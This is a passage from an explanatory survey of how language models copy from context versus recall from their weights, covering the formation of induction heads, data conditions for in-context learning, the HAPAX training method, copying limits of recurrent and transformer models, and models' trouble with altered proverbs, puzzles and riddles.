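where $p$ is the token's probability. If $p$ is 0.2, training pushes the logit up with a strength of 0.8. If $p$ is already 0.99, the strength is only 0.01. Once one mechanism predicts a token well, that token does little to train the other.

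### The sudden formation of induction heads

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by the fall in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. They found that this score was below 0.15 early in training, rose to about 0.4 between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and then stayed there. A score of 0.4 means that the correct token is typically about 1.5 times as probable at the 500th position as at the 50th. Heads with high prefix-matching scores appeared in the same window, which for large models is perhaps 1% to 2% of the way through training.

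The change is large enough to cause the only bump in the overall loss curve during training. Most skills, such as arithmetic, affect too few tokens to show up in the average loss. The final score was about the same in models of very different sizes, but a larger model already predicts the 50th token better, so the same further improvement may be harder to achieve.

No scheduled change in the training settings coincided with the jump, and it also occurred in some small models trained on different text. But the other models were trained on the same text in the same order, so their agreement on the timing is weaker evidence than it looks. Changing the architecture gives a better test. When Olsson and colleagues used mixed keys, which give even a single layer what an induction head needs, the jump came earlier in models with two or more layers.

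### Which part of the circuit comes first

Each of the two layers in an induction circuit is of little use without the other, so it isn't obvious how the circuit starts to form in training. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* explains this for a simplified task. The model reads $N$ item-label pairs, then one of the items again, and has to produce that item's label.

The analysis assumes that the weights start at zero, that every training step uses the exact average over all possible data, and that the data have no preferred directions. Under these assumptions, training can change the weights in only 19 independent ways, however large the model is. In experiments, only three of the 19 grew substantially, and together they make an induction head:

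- $\alpha$ is how strongly the first layer attends from each label to the item before it.
- $\beta$ is how strongly the second layer matches the final item with what the first layer found.
- $\gamma$ is how strongly the model outputs the label that the second layer found.

The team proved that they emerge in reverse order, with $\gamma$ first and $\alpha$ last. The times grow with the number of pairs as

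$$T_\gamma = \Theta(N), \qquad T_\beta = \Theta(N^2), \qquad T_\alpha = \Theta(N^2)$$

where $\Theta$ means "in proportion to, for large $N$". Doubling the number of pairs therefore makes the complete circuit take about four times as long to form.

Untrained attention spreads evenly and returns an average of everything in the context. This average includes the right label, so outputting it is slightly better than outputting nothing, and $\gamma$ grows. The first layer's untrained average also contains a trace of each item at the position of its label. That trace is enough for the second layer to start matching, though the signal is weak, which is why $\beta$ takes longer. Once the other two are in place, a sharper first layer brings a large improvement, and $\alpha$ grows quickly. (The proof adds further assumptions, including that the answer is always the label in the last pair.)

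*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) also reports, for a different task, that the second layer's matching grows faster than the first layer's attention to the previous token. The task's sequences consist of ten symbols, and each symbol depends on the one before it. At the start of training the loss is almost flat, and two weak regularities in the data push the weights in the right direction. One is that the next symbol is slightly more likely than chance to equal the symbol before the current one, which slightly favors attention to the previous token in the first layer. When the researchers removed this regularity from the data, that attention grew more slowly at first. Once the matching and the attention to the previous token are both strong enough, softmax sharpens the attention and the loss drops abruptly.

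In this task, the time to form the circuit grows roughly as $N/\log N$, where $N$ is now the length of the sequence. This is much slower growth than $N^2$, probably because the same ten symbols recur throughout a long sequence, whereas each item in the other task occurs only once before the model has to use it.

Training on real text may not follow the same order. Previous-token heads have other uses in a language model, such as joining the tokens of a split word, so they could form before any induction head uses them. Once they exist, prefix matching takes little more to appear, as an experiment in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* shows. The experiment inserted the output of a layer with previous-token heads, taken from a partly trained model, into an untrained copy of the same model. The best prefix-matching score among the untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The heads that responded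 most were also among the five best at the end of training, so their random starting weights already favoured matching.

### Rare items that come in clusters

A surname may appear twenty times in one article and then not again for millions of words. In 2022, Chan and colleagues tested whether training on patterns like this makes a model more likely to use its context. They gave the model several handwritten characters from the Omniglot dataset with their labels, then asked it to label one more. Each character kept its label throughout training, so the model could store the labels in its weights. If the character to be labelled also appeared in the context, the model could copy the label from there instead.

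Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, summarise the conditions that favoured context use: the character to be labelled also appears in the context, there are many different characters, and the drawings of each one vary. With other data, the model quickly learned the labels in its weights and never began to use the context. *An all-transistor physical-learning transformer can be trained to perform in-context learning* (2026), about a transformer built as an electronic circuit, gives a similar list for a related task. It explains the effect by noting that more classes and noisier examples are harder to memorise.

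According to the summary of related work for *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Chan and colleagues found that the two modes could coexist when a few classes were very common and many were rare. Data that favoured one mode had at first seemed to suppress the other. Natural language has a few very common words and many rare ones. The common words appear often enough for a model to store facts about them, while copying remains useful for the rare ones.

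### Context use that fades

In 2023, Singh and several of the same colleagues found that models that learn to use their context can stop doing so if training goes on long enough. Their 2025 experiment shows what replaces context use. They trained a transformer with two attention layers on 12,800 characters, with 20 drawings of each. Every training sequence had two labelled characters, and the character the model then had to label was always one of those two.

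One test swaps the labels that two characters had in training. Suppose character X had the label 24 in training and Y had 25. The context shows X with 25 and Y with 24, and the model must then label X. It outputs 25 if it follows the context and 24 if it follows its weights. Early in training, the model mostly followed the context. After about 20 million sequences, it nearly always gave the label from training.

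But the model still relied on its context. When the correct label was missing from the context, the model did barely better than chance. When the label was there but next to the wrong character, accuracy was 98.7%. So the weights stored which label belonged to each character, and the model used this to choose among the labels in its context. Singh and colleagues call this context-constrained in-weights learning. It doesn't fit fully under either pointing or continuing, and it resembles the Alamo example, in which a model could use a stored fact to choose between two words in a story.

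In both strategies, the second layer finds a label and copies it to the output. The first layer changes between them, as its heads stop attending to the previous token and attend to their own position instead. Singh and colleagues checked this by combining layers from different stages of training. Swapping in the second layer from the end of training barely changed the model's behaviour at nearly every earlier stage. When they froze the first layer, the model's behaviour stopped changing.

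Sharing also means that one strategy can help the other to form. Singh and colleagues trained a network on sequences with newly shuffled labels each time, so that only the context could give the answer. The network learned very slowly, but it learned quickly when they gave it the finished second layer from the earlier run. Context use therefore emerged more easily on data that could be solved without it. Second layers from a network that had learned only the mixed strategy helped only if they were taken between about 10 and 32 million sequences into its training. Once the mixed strategy had fully formed, training on the ordinary data no longer produced context use.

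Singh and colleagues reasoned that context use would last if it eventually worked as well as recalling the stored label. It had been at a disadvantage because the drawing in the context differed from the drawing to be labelled, while the stored label never changed. When they made the two drawings identical, context use no longer faded. A 12-layer model with MLPs gave a similar result, although its context use had not faded completely even when the drawings differed.

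This may be one reason language models keep copying. A surname in an article usually recurs as exactly the same tokens, like the identical drawings. New names also keep appearing in new text, so a model can never store them all, whereas the experiment had a fixed set of characters.

### How data diversity selects the circuit

Gibson and colleagues varied the diversity of the data directly. Each of their sequences comes from a Markov chain, a table that gives the probability of each possible next symbol given the current one. They fixed a set of $K$ tables before training and generated each training sequence from one of them.

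The model can predict the next symbol well in two ways. It can use what has followed the current symbol earlier in the sequence, which works for any table, even one absent from training. A form of induction head does this by averaging over all the earlier matches. The model can also infer which of the $K$ tables produced the sequence and recall that table from its weights. This second method predicts well from a shorter sequence, but it fails on new tables.

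The recall circuit is quite different from an induction head. The first layer represents each pair of neighbouring symbols. The second attention layer averages these representations over the whole sequence into one vector, which identifies the table, and the last MLP combines that vector with the current symbol to make the prediction. When Gibson and colleagues took the vector from a sequence based on table B and inserted it while the model was processing a sequence based on table A, the model made its predictions from table B. This is a very small-scale example of continuing, because the model uses the context to identify the table and gets the probabilities from its weights.

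| Number of tables | First good strategy | After much longer training |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 94 | Recall | Recall |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Induction | Recall |
| Above about 7,000 | Induction | Induction |

The lower boundary depends on a race. The time an induction head takes to form hardly depends on the number of tables, but memorising takes longer when there are more of them. Gibson and colleagues describe the competition with a mixture

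$$p = \vartheta\,p_a + (1-\vartheta)\,p_b$$

in which $p_a$ and $p_b$ are the probabilities that two circuits give to the correct next symbol, and $\vartheta$ is the weight on the first. Training raises $\vartheta$ whenever $p_a$ is larger than $p_b$. It also trains each circuit in proportion to its weight, so a circuit that falls behind learns more slowly, and a small early lead can settle the outcome. With exactly 94 tables, runs that differed in their random seed either formed an induction head early or never formed one.

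Two interventions support this account. Slowing only the training of the first layer's attention to the previous symbol roughly doubled the lower boundary. Giving the model the table's identity, which makes memorising faster, raised it about tenfold. In both cases recall prevailed with more tables than before, although the data were the same.

The upper boundary seems to depend on how much the model can store. It is less certain than the lower one because training runs are finite. Gibson and colleagues measured how long induction lasted before recall overtook it and found that the time grew roughly as $(7{,}000 - K)^{-2}$, which becomes infinite at $K = 7{,}000$. A second estimate, from the share of tables the model memorised, gave about 5,000. Between the two boundaries, the model first learns a general method and then replaces it with a memorised one, much as Singh and colleagues saw.

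### Duplication and model size

With a fixed amount of training, fewer tables mean more sequences from each, so the experiment also shows the effect of repetition. Beyond about 256 tables, the share the model memorised fell steadily. The model's capacity also mattered. In a simplified version of the recall circuit, the largest number of tables for which recall was worthwhile grew roughly exponentially, up to a point, with the length of the vector that identifies the table. Removing one hidden layer from the MLP that decodes this vector cut that number tenfold.

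These models memorise tables rather than passages, but the same two factors affect verbatim memorisation. Repetition makes it more likely, and larger models generally memorise more than smaller ones. Models of similar size can still differ. Llama 1 65B is nearly as large as Llama 3.1 70B, but in Cooper and colleagues' tests it had memorised much less of *Harry Potter*, probably because the book and quotations from it appeared many more times in the newer model's training.

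*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* uses Omniglot to test the number of stored weights separately from the number of processing steps. A looped model ran the same four layers three times, so it took as many steps as an ordinary 12-layer model but had a third as many layers of weights. When the answer could come from either the context or memorized labels, the looped model kept more of its ability to use the context than the 12-layer model did, but it memorized the labels less well. When only the context could give the answer, the looped model learned to use it sooner, though both models ended close to 100% accuracy.

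### Training with less reward for copying

If repeats within a text are what rewards pointing, removing that reward should produce a model that points less. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* tests this with a training method called HAPAX, after *hapax legomenon*, the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. The model still reads every token, but the tokens that an induction head could predict don't count towards the loss. With $x_j$ for the token at position $j$, the method leaves out the positions

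$$\mathcal{M} = \{\, j : (x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \text{ for some } i < j \,\}$$

In a text that mentions "Mrs Dursley" twice, the second "Dursley" doesn't count, because an induction head can predict it from the first mention. The second "Mrs" still counts unless the same word comes before it both times, since an induction head couldn't otherwise predict it.

The team trained two billion-parameter models on the same text, one normally and one with HAPAX, which left out 31.7% of the tokens. To measure copying, they gave each model 25 random tokens, repeated all but the last, and checked whether the model supplied it. By the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. The team also trained a third model for 5,000 steps, leaving out the same number of tokens at random. At 5,000 steps, this model copied correctly 93.5% of the time, compared with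 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the HAPAX model. HAPAX therefore reduced copying because of which tokens it left out, not how many.

The usual sudden formation of induction heads didn't happen in the HAPAX model either. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, most of them in an early spike. In the HAPAX model only one did, after about 1,800 steps. Six of the ten highest-scoring HAPAX heads made the matching token less likely.

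The team mainly wanted to know whether HAPAX could still learn a task from examples when the prompt didn't contain the answer. For example, the prompt might be "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" and the answer "Cairo". They tested 34 of these tasks, which they call abstractive, with five examples in each prompt. HAPAX and the ordinary model differed significantly on 22 tasks, and HAPAX did better on 13 of these. Their average accuracy was nearly the same, at 19.5% for HAPAX and 20.6% for the other model.

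But in some of these tasks, the right answer often appears in one of the examples by chance. For instance, the task of naming the instrument a musician plays has only four possible answers. The team therefore repeated the tests with examples that never had the same answer as the question. This time, 28 tasks showed a significant difference, and HAPAX did better on 26 of them. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, including results for a stricter version of HAPAX.

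| Kind of task | Ordinary | HAPAX | Stricter | Ordinary, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded | Stricter, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing or counting letters | 28.6 | 27.3 | 15.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 | 19.1 |
| Word forms, synonyms, antonyms | 30.3 | 39.8 | 18.3 | 30.3 | 39.9 | 18.3 |
| Facts | 18.1 | 18.8 | 10.0 | 12.4 | 21.4 | 12.9 |
| Translation into English | 4.3 | 6.1 | 7.9 | 4.3 | 6.1 | 7.9 |
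| Classifying or answering from a passage | 39.2 | 9.4 | 0.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 | 1.1 |
| All 34 tasks | 20.6 | 19.5 | 10.9 | 15.1 | 22.1 | 12.8 |

The 26 out of 28 figure overstates how good HAPAX is. When a task has four possible answers and the examples show only wrong ones, a model that tends to copy is bound to do badly. On the instrument task, the ordinary model's accuracy fell from 23.9% to zero. This shows how much it had been copying, but HAPAX scored only 3.5%, so the result doesn't show that HAPAX could do the task. Translation and word forms are better evidence because they have so many possible answers that excluding the right one from the examples changed almost nothing. In these two groups, eight tasks showed a significant difference, and HAPAX did better on all of them.

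The stricter version also left out tokens that were merely similar to an earlier continuation, such as "National" with and without a space before it. This removed 52.5% of the training signal. Copying fell by 89%, and the model did better than the ordinary one on only 7 of the 24 tasks with a significant difference, or 16 of 26 with the answer excluded. The team attributes the damage to the loss of useful training unrelated to copying. Even so, this model named capitals about as well as the ordinary one (29.1% against 29.6%) and was the best of the three at translation.

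HAPAX did clearly worse than the ordinary model when the answer was in the prompt. When asked for the first of five words, the ordinary model was right 95.6% of the time and HAPAX 17.1%. Absolute scores on many other tasks, such as translation, are low, so the comparison is between fairly weak models. Two more runs with different random seeds, and one pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters, showed the same general pattern.

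### Whether copying is the root of in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues' argument about large models rests mostly on when the in-context learning score jumps, and the HAPAX results suggest that this jump mainly reflects copying. The HAPAX model's score never jumped and later fell, yet the model learned to do new tasks from examples at about the same stage of training as the ordinary model. When the HAPAX researchers calculated the score only from tokens that an induction head could not predict, the ordinary model's jump also disappeared, and the two models did not differ significantly.

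Yin and Steinhardt had already questioned the link in 2025 by removing heads from trained models. According to *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, they found that learning from examples depends mainly on function-vector heads, which pass on a summary of the task. To find these heads, researchers shuffle the answers in the examples, pairing Greece with Beijing for instance, so that the examples no longer show what the task is. They then replace one head's output with its average output on correct examples of the same task. If the right answer becomes more likely, that head carries information about the task.

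Yin and Steinhardt also noticed that many function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training. This left open the weaker claim that a model must go through a copying stage before it can learn tasks from examples. HAPAX is evidence against that too, because its function-vector heads developed without the usual burst of induction heads, and removing these function-vector heads still harmed its performance. Copying could still play a smaller role, since HAPAX weakened prefix matching without eliminating it, and a few weak induction heads might be enough for function-vector heads to start to develop.

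Gibson and colleagues' small models could learn from their context without an induction head. When the vector that normally identifies a table was long enough to hold all of that table's probabilities, and the training data were diverse enough, the recall circuit could also predict sequences from new tables. A model can therefore learn from its context by summarising it, without looking up earlier matches.

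How much a model relies on induction heads also depends on how it was trained. In language models with up to three billion parameters, removing induction heads harmed learning from examples more in looped models, and in models built by duplicating layers during training, than in ordinary ones. Previous-token heads may be a more basic requirement. Removing two of them from the ordinary model in the HAPAX experiment brought its accuracy close to zero, while the HAPAX models, which had spread the work across more heads, lost less accuracy.

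## What copying tasks show about the limits of pointing

Ordinary text is a poor test of how well a model copies, because a model that repeats a line of Hamlet correctly may have copied it, recalled it or both. Researchers who want to measure pointing alone therefore use random strings, such as "k 4 w b 9 r". The model learned the symbols in training but not this order, so to repeat the string it must take the order from the context.

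The simplest task is to repeat the string. In other versions, the model has to repeat it backwards, or gets one symbol and has to give the one just after or just before it. Each task becomes harder when symbols recur. Scoring is usually as strict as in extraction tests, so one wrong symbol makes the whole copy wrong.

### What a fixed memory can hold

A transformer stores keys and values for every position it has read, so its memory grows with the text. Recurrent networks, including newer ones called state space models, compress everything they have read into a state of fixed size. They need much less computation to process long texts, but *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) showed that the fixed-size state also limits copying.

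Their proof is a counting argument. Once a recurrent model has read the string, everything it writes depends on its state. If the state can take $|S|$ different values, the model can produce at most $|S|$ different copies. But there are $D^L$ strings of length $L$ in an alphabet of $D$ symbols, so on random strings

$$\text{error} \ge 1 - \frac{|S|}{D^L}$$

To copy even half of all strings of $L$ tokens from a vocabulary of $D$, the model needs a state of at least $L \log_2 D - 1$ bits. A state of 1,000 numbers with 32 bits each has 32,000 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 15.6 bits, so this state could hold roughly 2,000 random tokens.

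Jelassi and colleagues also constructed a two-layer transformer that copies much longer strings. Like an induction head with a longer match, it finds the earlier place where the last $n$ tokens occurred and copies the token that came next. This works as long as no run of $n$ tokens occurs twice. In a random string of $L$ tokens drawn from a vocabulary of $D$, the probability of such a repeat is below $L^2 D^{-n}$. For 300 random letters, this bound is about 20% with $n$ = 4 and 0.8% with $n$ = 5. Each extra token matched divides the bound by 26, so a slightly larger transformer can copy much longer strings.

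To see what models learn in practice, Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers and Mamba, a leading state space model, with about 160 million parameters each. The transformers learned to copy strings of up to 300 letters from about a hundredth of the examples that Mamba needed. They report that Mamba remained this slow even with a state large enough to store the whole string. The counting argument therefore doesn't explain why Mamba had difficulty learning to copy. In another test, models trained on strings of up to 50 tokens had to copy longer ones. Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded the training length. The transformers' accuracy declined gradually, and one with a position encoding designed for n-gram matching still copied accurately at 1,000 tokens.

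Jelassi and colleagues found the same difference in existing language models when they compared Mamba models with Pythia transformers trained on the same text. Given a list of names and phone numbers and asked for one person's number, the transformers did better than Mamba models with ten times as many parameters. Yet the Mamba models had lower perplexity than Pythia models of similar size, so a model can predict text well on average and still be weak at pointing. The team recommends hybrid models that give a recurrent network some way to look back at the text.

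### Why repeated tokens confuse the pointer

Suppose a model has to copy the string P A Q A R and has written P A Q A so far. The next letter should be R. A head that matches only the last token finds three earlier A's. Two of them, one in the original and one in the copy, are followed by Q, and only one is followed by R, so most of the matches favour Q. A head that matches the last two tokens finds only one earlier "Q A", and the next letter there is R.

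A longer match resolves the ambiguity only if the longer run is unique. When Jelassi and colleagues tested their trained transformers on strings with duplicated runs, copying failed once the runs were too long, as expected of models that match n-grams. In a string of 300 b's, matching doesn't help because all runs of the same length are identical, so the model needs a count of the b's it has already written.

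### Looking right and looking left

*Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) compares what theory predicts for these tasks with what large language models do. The theory uses C-RASP, a small programming language that describes computations transformers can perform. Earlier work proved that, under an idealised form of training, a transformer that learns a task on short inputs will also do it on longer ones if a C-RASP program for the task exists. If no such program exists, experiments suggest the transformer will fail on longer inputs.

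Veitsman and colleagues showed that whether a program exists depends on repetition, not direction. When a cue occurs several times, a program exists for finding the neighbour of its first occurrence but not of its last. Attention covers only the text so far, so a program can identify the first occurrence by checking that the token hasn't appeared before, but it can't check at any occurrence whether the token will appear again, as it would need to do to identify the last.

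The next tests used Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion. The strings contained 10 to 50 letters and digits, and most prompts included five solved examples.

| Task | Does theory predict success on longer strings? | Pretrained models, up to 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour of a cue that occurs once | Yes | Good to the right, worse to the left |
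| Neighbour of a repeated cue's first occurrence | Yes | Poor |
| Neighbour of a repeated cue's last occurrence | No | Poor |
| Copy a string without repeats | Yes | Nearly perfect forwards, worse backwards |
| Copy a string with repeats | No | Nearly perfect forwards, worse backwards |

Every model did better to the right than to the left and better forwards than backwards. The same was true when the prompt contained only examples, so the models weren't simply misunderstanding words such as "left". The theory doesn't predict this asymmetry. It also doesn't explain why the models did badly with a cue's first occurrence, or why they copied strings with repeats so well. But its predictions are about inputs longer than those in training, and 50 tokens is very short for these models.

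The difference between the directions seems to come from which heads training builds. Both directions can use a previous-token head, which marks each position with the token before it. An induction head searches these marks for the cue and so finds the token to the cue's right. An anti-induction head searches for the cue itself and copies the mark there, which identifies the token to the cue's left. The two circuits are equally simple, but phrases in ordinary text often recur in the same order and rarely in reverse.

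Ablation supports this explanation. Removing induction heads ruined forward copying and had little effect on backward copying, while removing anti-induction heads did the opposite. Fine-tuning, or further training on a particular task, strengthened whichever heads the task required. After Veitsman and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, the asymmetry largely disappeared.

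Fine-tuning didn't remove the difficulty with repeats. The team fine-tuned a model on inputs of up to 100 tokens and tested it on inputs of 101 to 200. Accuracy stayed perfect on every task with a C-RASP program and fell on every task without one. The team tested only this model, which used an older type of position encoding, so the close agreement with theory may not extend to newer designs.

Larger models also made errors when they copied longer text with repeats. Veitsman and colleagues gave them paragraphs of about 500 tokens of scrambled Lorem Ipsum, the mock Latin used as filler text. Almost every error began just after an ambiguous token, one that different tokens followed elsewhere in the paragraph. Some errors were long insertions, and the model never recovered from them. The pattern is a little less striking because Lorem Ipsum has a small vocabulary, so many of its tokens are probably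 ambiguous. The same models perfectly copied passages from research papers published in April 2025. In normal English, grammar and meaning help a model choose between matches, so continuing may prevent some pointing errors.

The asymmetry also appeared in a practical task. Programmers' version histories list changes from newest to oldest, each with a meaningless identifier. Llama models were almost perfect at listing changes to undo, which go in the same order as the history, but did worse at listing changes to reapply, which go in reverse order.

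### Recalling the item after the cue

Psychologists study memory with lists of words, and two 2026 studies adapted their methods to language models. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* gave models 500 common words in random order, followed by a repeat of the middle word, and averaged the predictions over 5,000 shuffles to cancel out ordinary associations between words. People who recall a word from a list tend to recall nearby words on either side next, with a slight preference for later ones. The instruction-tuned versions of Mistral, Qwen and Gemma favoured only the word that had come immediately after the repeated word in the list. In Llama, the probabilities were almost flat.

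The preference is weak in absolute terms. The base version of Gemma had one of the strongest, and it gave the next word a probability of 7.1%. One repeated word is little evidence that the whole list is about to repeat, so this measure can be misleading about how well a model copies. When the prompt contained examples of 14-letter lists followed by exact copies, the instruction-tuned Llama moved on to the correct next letter 98% of the time.

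Removing its 50 strongest induction heads cut that figure to 28%, while removing 50 random heads left it at 90%. Removing heads had less consistent effects in the 500-word test. In the instruction-tuned Mistral, the probability of the next word was 1.4% without the top 100 induction heads and 6.9% without 100 random heads. But in the base version of Gemma, removing 100 random heads also eliminated most of the preference, leaving 0.5%.

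Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested whether a second cue word helps models choose between matches. Their prompts contained five three-word sequences, separated by 200 random tokens. All five had the same middle word but different first and last words. The prompt ended with the first two words of one sequence, so only a match on both could identify the right third word. Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma usually gave the right word the highest probability. The third words of the other sequences often had smaller probability peaks, which suggests that matches on the shared word alone also contributed. Removing induction heads often made the right word stand out less.

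The position of the sequence also mattered. Bajaj and colleagues conclude that recall is weakest in the middle of the prompt, consistent with an effect other researchers call "lost in the middle". Their detailed results are more mixed, as several models did best with sequences near the end and worse with earlier ones. In a related test with one repeated cue, Mistral favoured what had followed the cue's later occurrences, while Falcon-Mamba, a recurrent model with 7 billion parameters, favoured what had followed the early ones.

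In the same study, three later recurrent models, Mamba, Falcon-Mamba and RecurrentGemma, all favoured the token after a repeated cue, as transformers do. Removing the 5% of Falcon-Mamba's internal channels that contributed most to this preference reduced it by 93%, while removing random channels reduced it by 11%. When sequences overlapped, Mamba and Falcon-Mamba were less reliable than the transformers, but RecurrentGemma usually found the right word. RecurrentGemma is a hybrid with attention over roughly the last 2,000 tokens, enough to cover these prompts, so it may not have had to rely on its recurrent state. None of these tests required a model to copy a long string exactly, and the counting argument still applies to any model whose whole memory has a fixed size.

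### Exact copying in leading models

Leading models still made copying mistakes in 2026, mostly on repetitive strings. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus in June. One task used strings of two symbols. Each string was built by starting with one symbol and repeatedly writing the string twice with a random symbol in between, so 0 might become 010 and then 0100010. The strings had between 128 and about 4,000 symbols, well within the length the models can read. All five models failed on a substantial share of them, and accuracy on longer inputs often fell well below 50%. Gemini ran with low reasoning, and DeepSeek and Qwen ran with reasoning off, so these three had little or no chance to plan or check their copies.

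In another test, the team repeated a block of 4 to 10 letters up to a length of 1,000 and changed some letters at random. The more blocks were left unchanged, the worse GPT-5.5, Gemini and Qwen copied the string. This is the opposite of what a shortage of memory would cause, since a repetitive string contains less information than a random one.

Wen and colleagues explain the errors by distinguishing two ways to copy. A model can match the last few tokens, which fails when those tokens recur, or it can track its position and fetch the 57th symbol when it has written 56. The second way works for any string, but how far back the model must look depends on the string's length. They proved that a one-layer transformer with the usual relative position encodings can't copy every string of up to five symbols drawn from a two-symbol alphabet, while a two-layer one can copy long strings by position.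 In small models trained to copy, attention showed signs of both methods. Large models have more than enough layers, so their errors probably come from what training favours.

Numbering tokens by line and by place within the line makes copying by position easier, because a symbol and its copy then have the same place on their lines. Wen and colleagues trained language models with 1.4 billion parameters this way and fine-tuned them on copying. At the longest length tested, the model with line-based numbering copied 87.3% of the nested strings correctly, while a model with ordinary position encoding copied none. The method needs line breaks, though the team also designed a version that learns where lines should begin.

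In October, *Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found the same contrast in GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5. The models copied random letters almost perfectly but sometimes failed badly on long runs of one letter. Asked to copy 300 b's, Qwen3.5 wrote 79,984 characters. In other cases it stopped early or wrote nothing. Neither study covers the newest models from OpenAI and Google.

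A run of b's is hard to count because every b gives an attention head essentially the same value vector, so moving attention from one b to another doesn't change the head's output. The length of the run affects the output only through how much attention is left for other tokens, such as a marker at the start, and rounding eventually erases that difference. Guo and colleagues proved that once that happens, in transformers with certain simple position encodings, adding another b leaves the prediction exactly the same. If such a model then correctly writes the 300th b, it must also write a 301st. The proof doesn't cover rotary encoding, which most current models use, but small models with rotary encoding also copied repeated letters less reliably. Near the longest length in their training, about 2,000 letters, they copied 97% of random strings but only 26% of strings with a single repeated letter.

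Guo and colleagues solved the problem in a two-layer model by rotating the value vectors to record each token's distance from a start marker. Four heads record the remainders when that distance is divided by 5, 7, 11 and 13, with one divisor per head. At distance 17, the remainders are 2, 3, 6 and 4, and no other distance below 5,005, the product of the four divisors, gives the same combination. The model copied strings of up to 5,000 letters almost perfectly, though it had trained on strings of at most 2,000. Its accuracy on random strings collapsed just past 5,005, which is strong evidence that it was copying by position.

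Copying can also fail in real documents. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could reproduce exact passages from contracts, scientific papers and code, and found two main types of error. Sometimes the model replaced a word with a plausible alternative, apparently continuing the text instead of pointing to the source. Other times it copied past the end of the passage. Both errors tended to happen where the logit of the next source token was close to that of its strongest competitor. The team then took three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and added a small component that controls when copying starts, how far it goes and when it stops. The share of exact copies rose by about 35% in relative terms, with the models' own weights unchanged.

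## What models do when context and memory disagree

A familiar text with one detail changed, such as the altered line from Hamlet, puts the context and the weights in conflict, which a random string does not. For example, if a prompt asks for a sentence that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends with "heavy", a model may follow the request or continue the proverb with "fonder".

The contest behind *Inverse Scaling* produced a set of 936 such prompts, called Memo Trap. The organisers compared the probabilities each model gave to the two endings. People agreed with the intended ending in every example they checked, but larger models of 2022 and 2023 generally did worse than smaller ones. The same happened on Redefine, a task that gave familiar symbols new meanings, such as 462 for π. The organisers suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in training.

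*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), however, found that performance recovered in the largest models on six of the contest's eleven winning tasks. With one worked example in the prompt, all eleven showed either a recovery or a flat trend.

### Altered puzzles

Altered puzzles are harder than altered proverbs because the prompt usually doesn't contain the new answer. The model has to detect the change and work out the answer from it.

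*Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, April 2025) tested this with 158 pairs of short problems in Chinese, mostly at elementary-school level. Annotators had to change as few words of each original problem as possible while making the old solution method useless. One original asks when two cars will meet if they start 300 km apart and drive toward each other. In the altered version they drive in opposite directions, so they never meet. Each model answered every problem five times, and GPT-4o graded the answers.

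The team also tested whether models were treating the changes as typing errors. They repeated the test, this time assuring the model that the problem was correct and telling it to follow the literal meaning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

| Model | Original | Altered | Original, with instruction | Altered, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 86.1 | 29.9 | 86.2 | 41.0 |
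| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5 | 22.7 | 86.1 | 26.3 |
| GPT-4.5 | 80.9 | 26.6 | 79.0 | 37.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 81.9 | 20.9 | 44.4 | 31.9 |

Part of the gap exists because the annotators chose original problems that leading models could solve. But scores of 20% to 30% are low for problems this easy. Reasoning at length didn't help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 26.8% on the altered problems without it and 25.1% with it.

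Some of the failures came from models answering as if every problem had a solution. On the 32 altered text problems that had none, no model in the main comparison scored above 14%. They don't explain the whole result, though, since o1 would still have scored only about 34% without them. Examples in the prompt helped a little. The original problem and its solution raised scores on the altered version by about 5 points on average, and five other altered problems raised them by about 10.

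For *PHANTOM RECALL* (October 2025), Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues wrote 149 variants of 25 well-known puzzles. Models were almost perfect on the originals, but on the variants o3 scored 59.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues conclude that models do significantly worse than people on the variants and often reproduce a stock solution that no longer fits. They present the gap between o3 and GPT-4o as a benefit of reasoning before answering, but these are different models, so reasoning may not be the only cause.

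Some wrong answers to these variants may not come from memory, because some variants contain a new trick that a model could miss even if it had never seen the original. In one, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without a bridge and without getting any fur wet. The familiar solution is that the river is frozen, but the weather makes that implausible. The alternative is that the dog is bald.

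*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) made 97 well-known puzzles easy enough to answer with common sense. Every model tested did much better on the original puzzles than on the easy versions.

### Riddles without a trick

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) did the same with riddles in *The Riddle Riddle* and directly compared models with people. In one of their 30 riddles, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The answer is that his horse is called Sunday. In the look-alike, he rides out on Monday, the next day, so there is nothing to solve.

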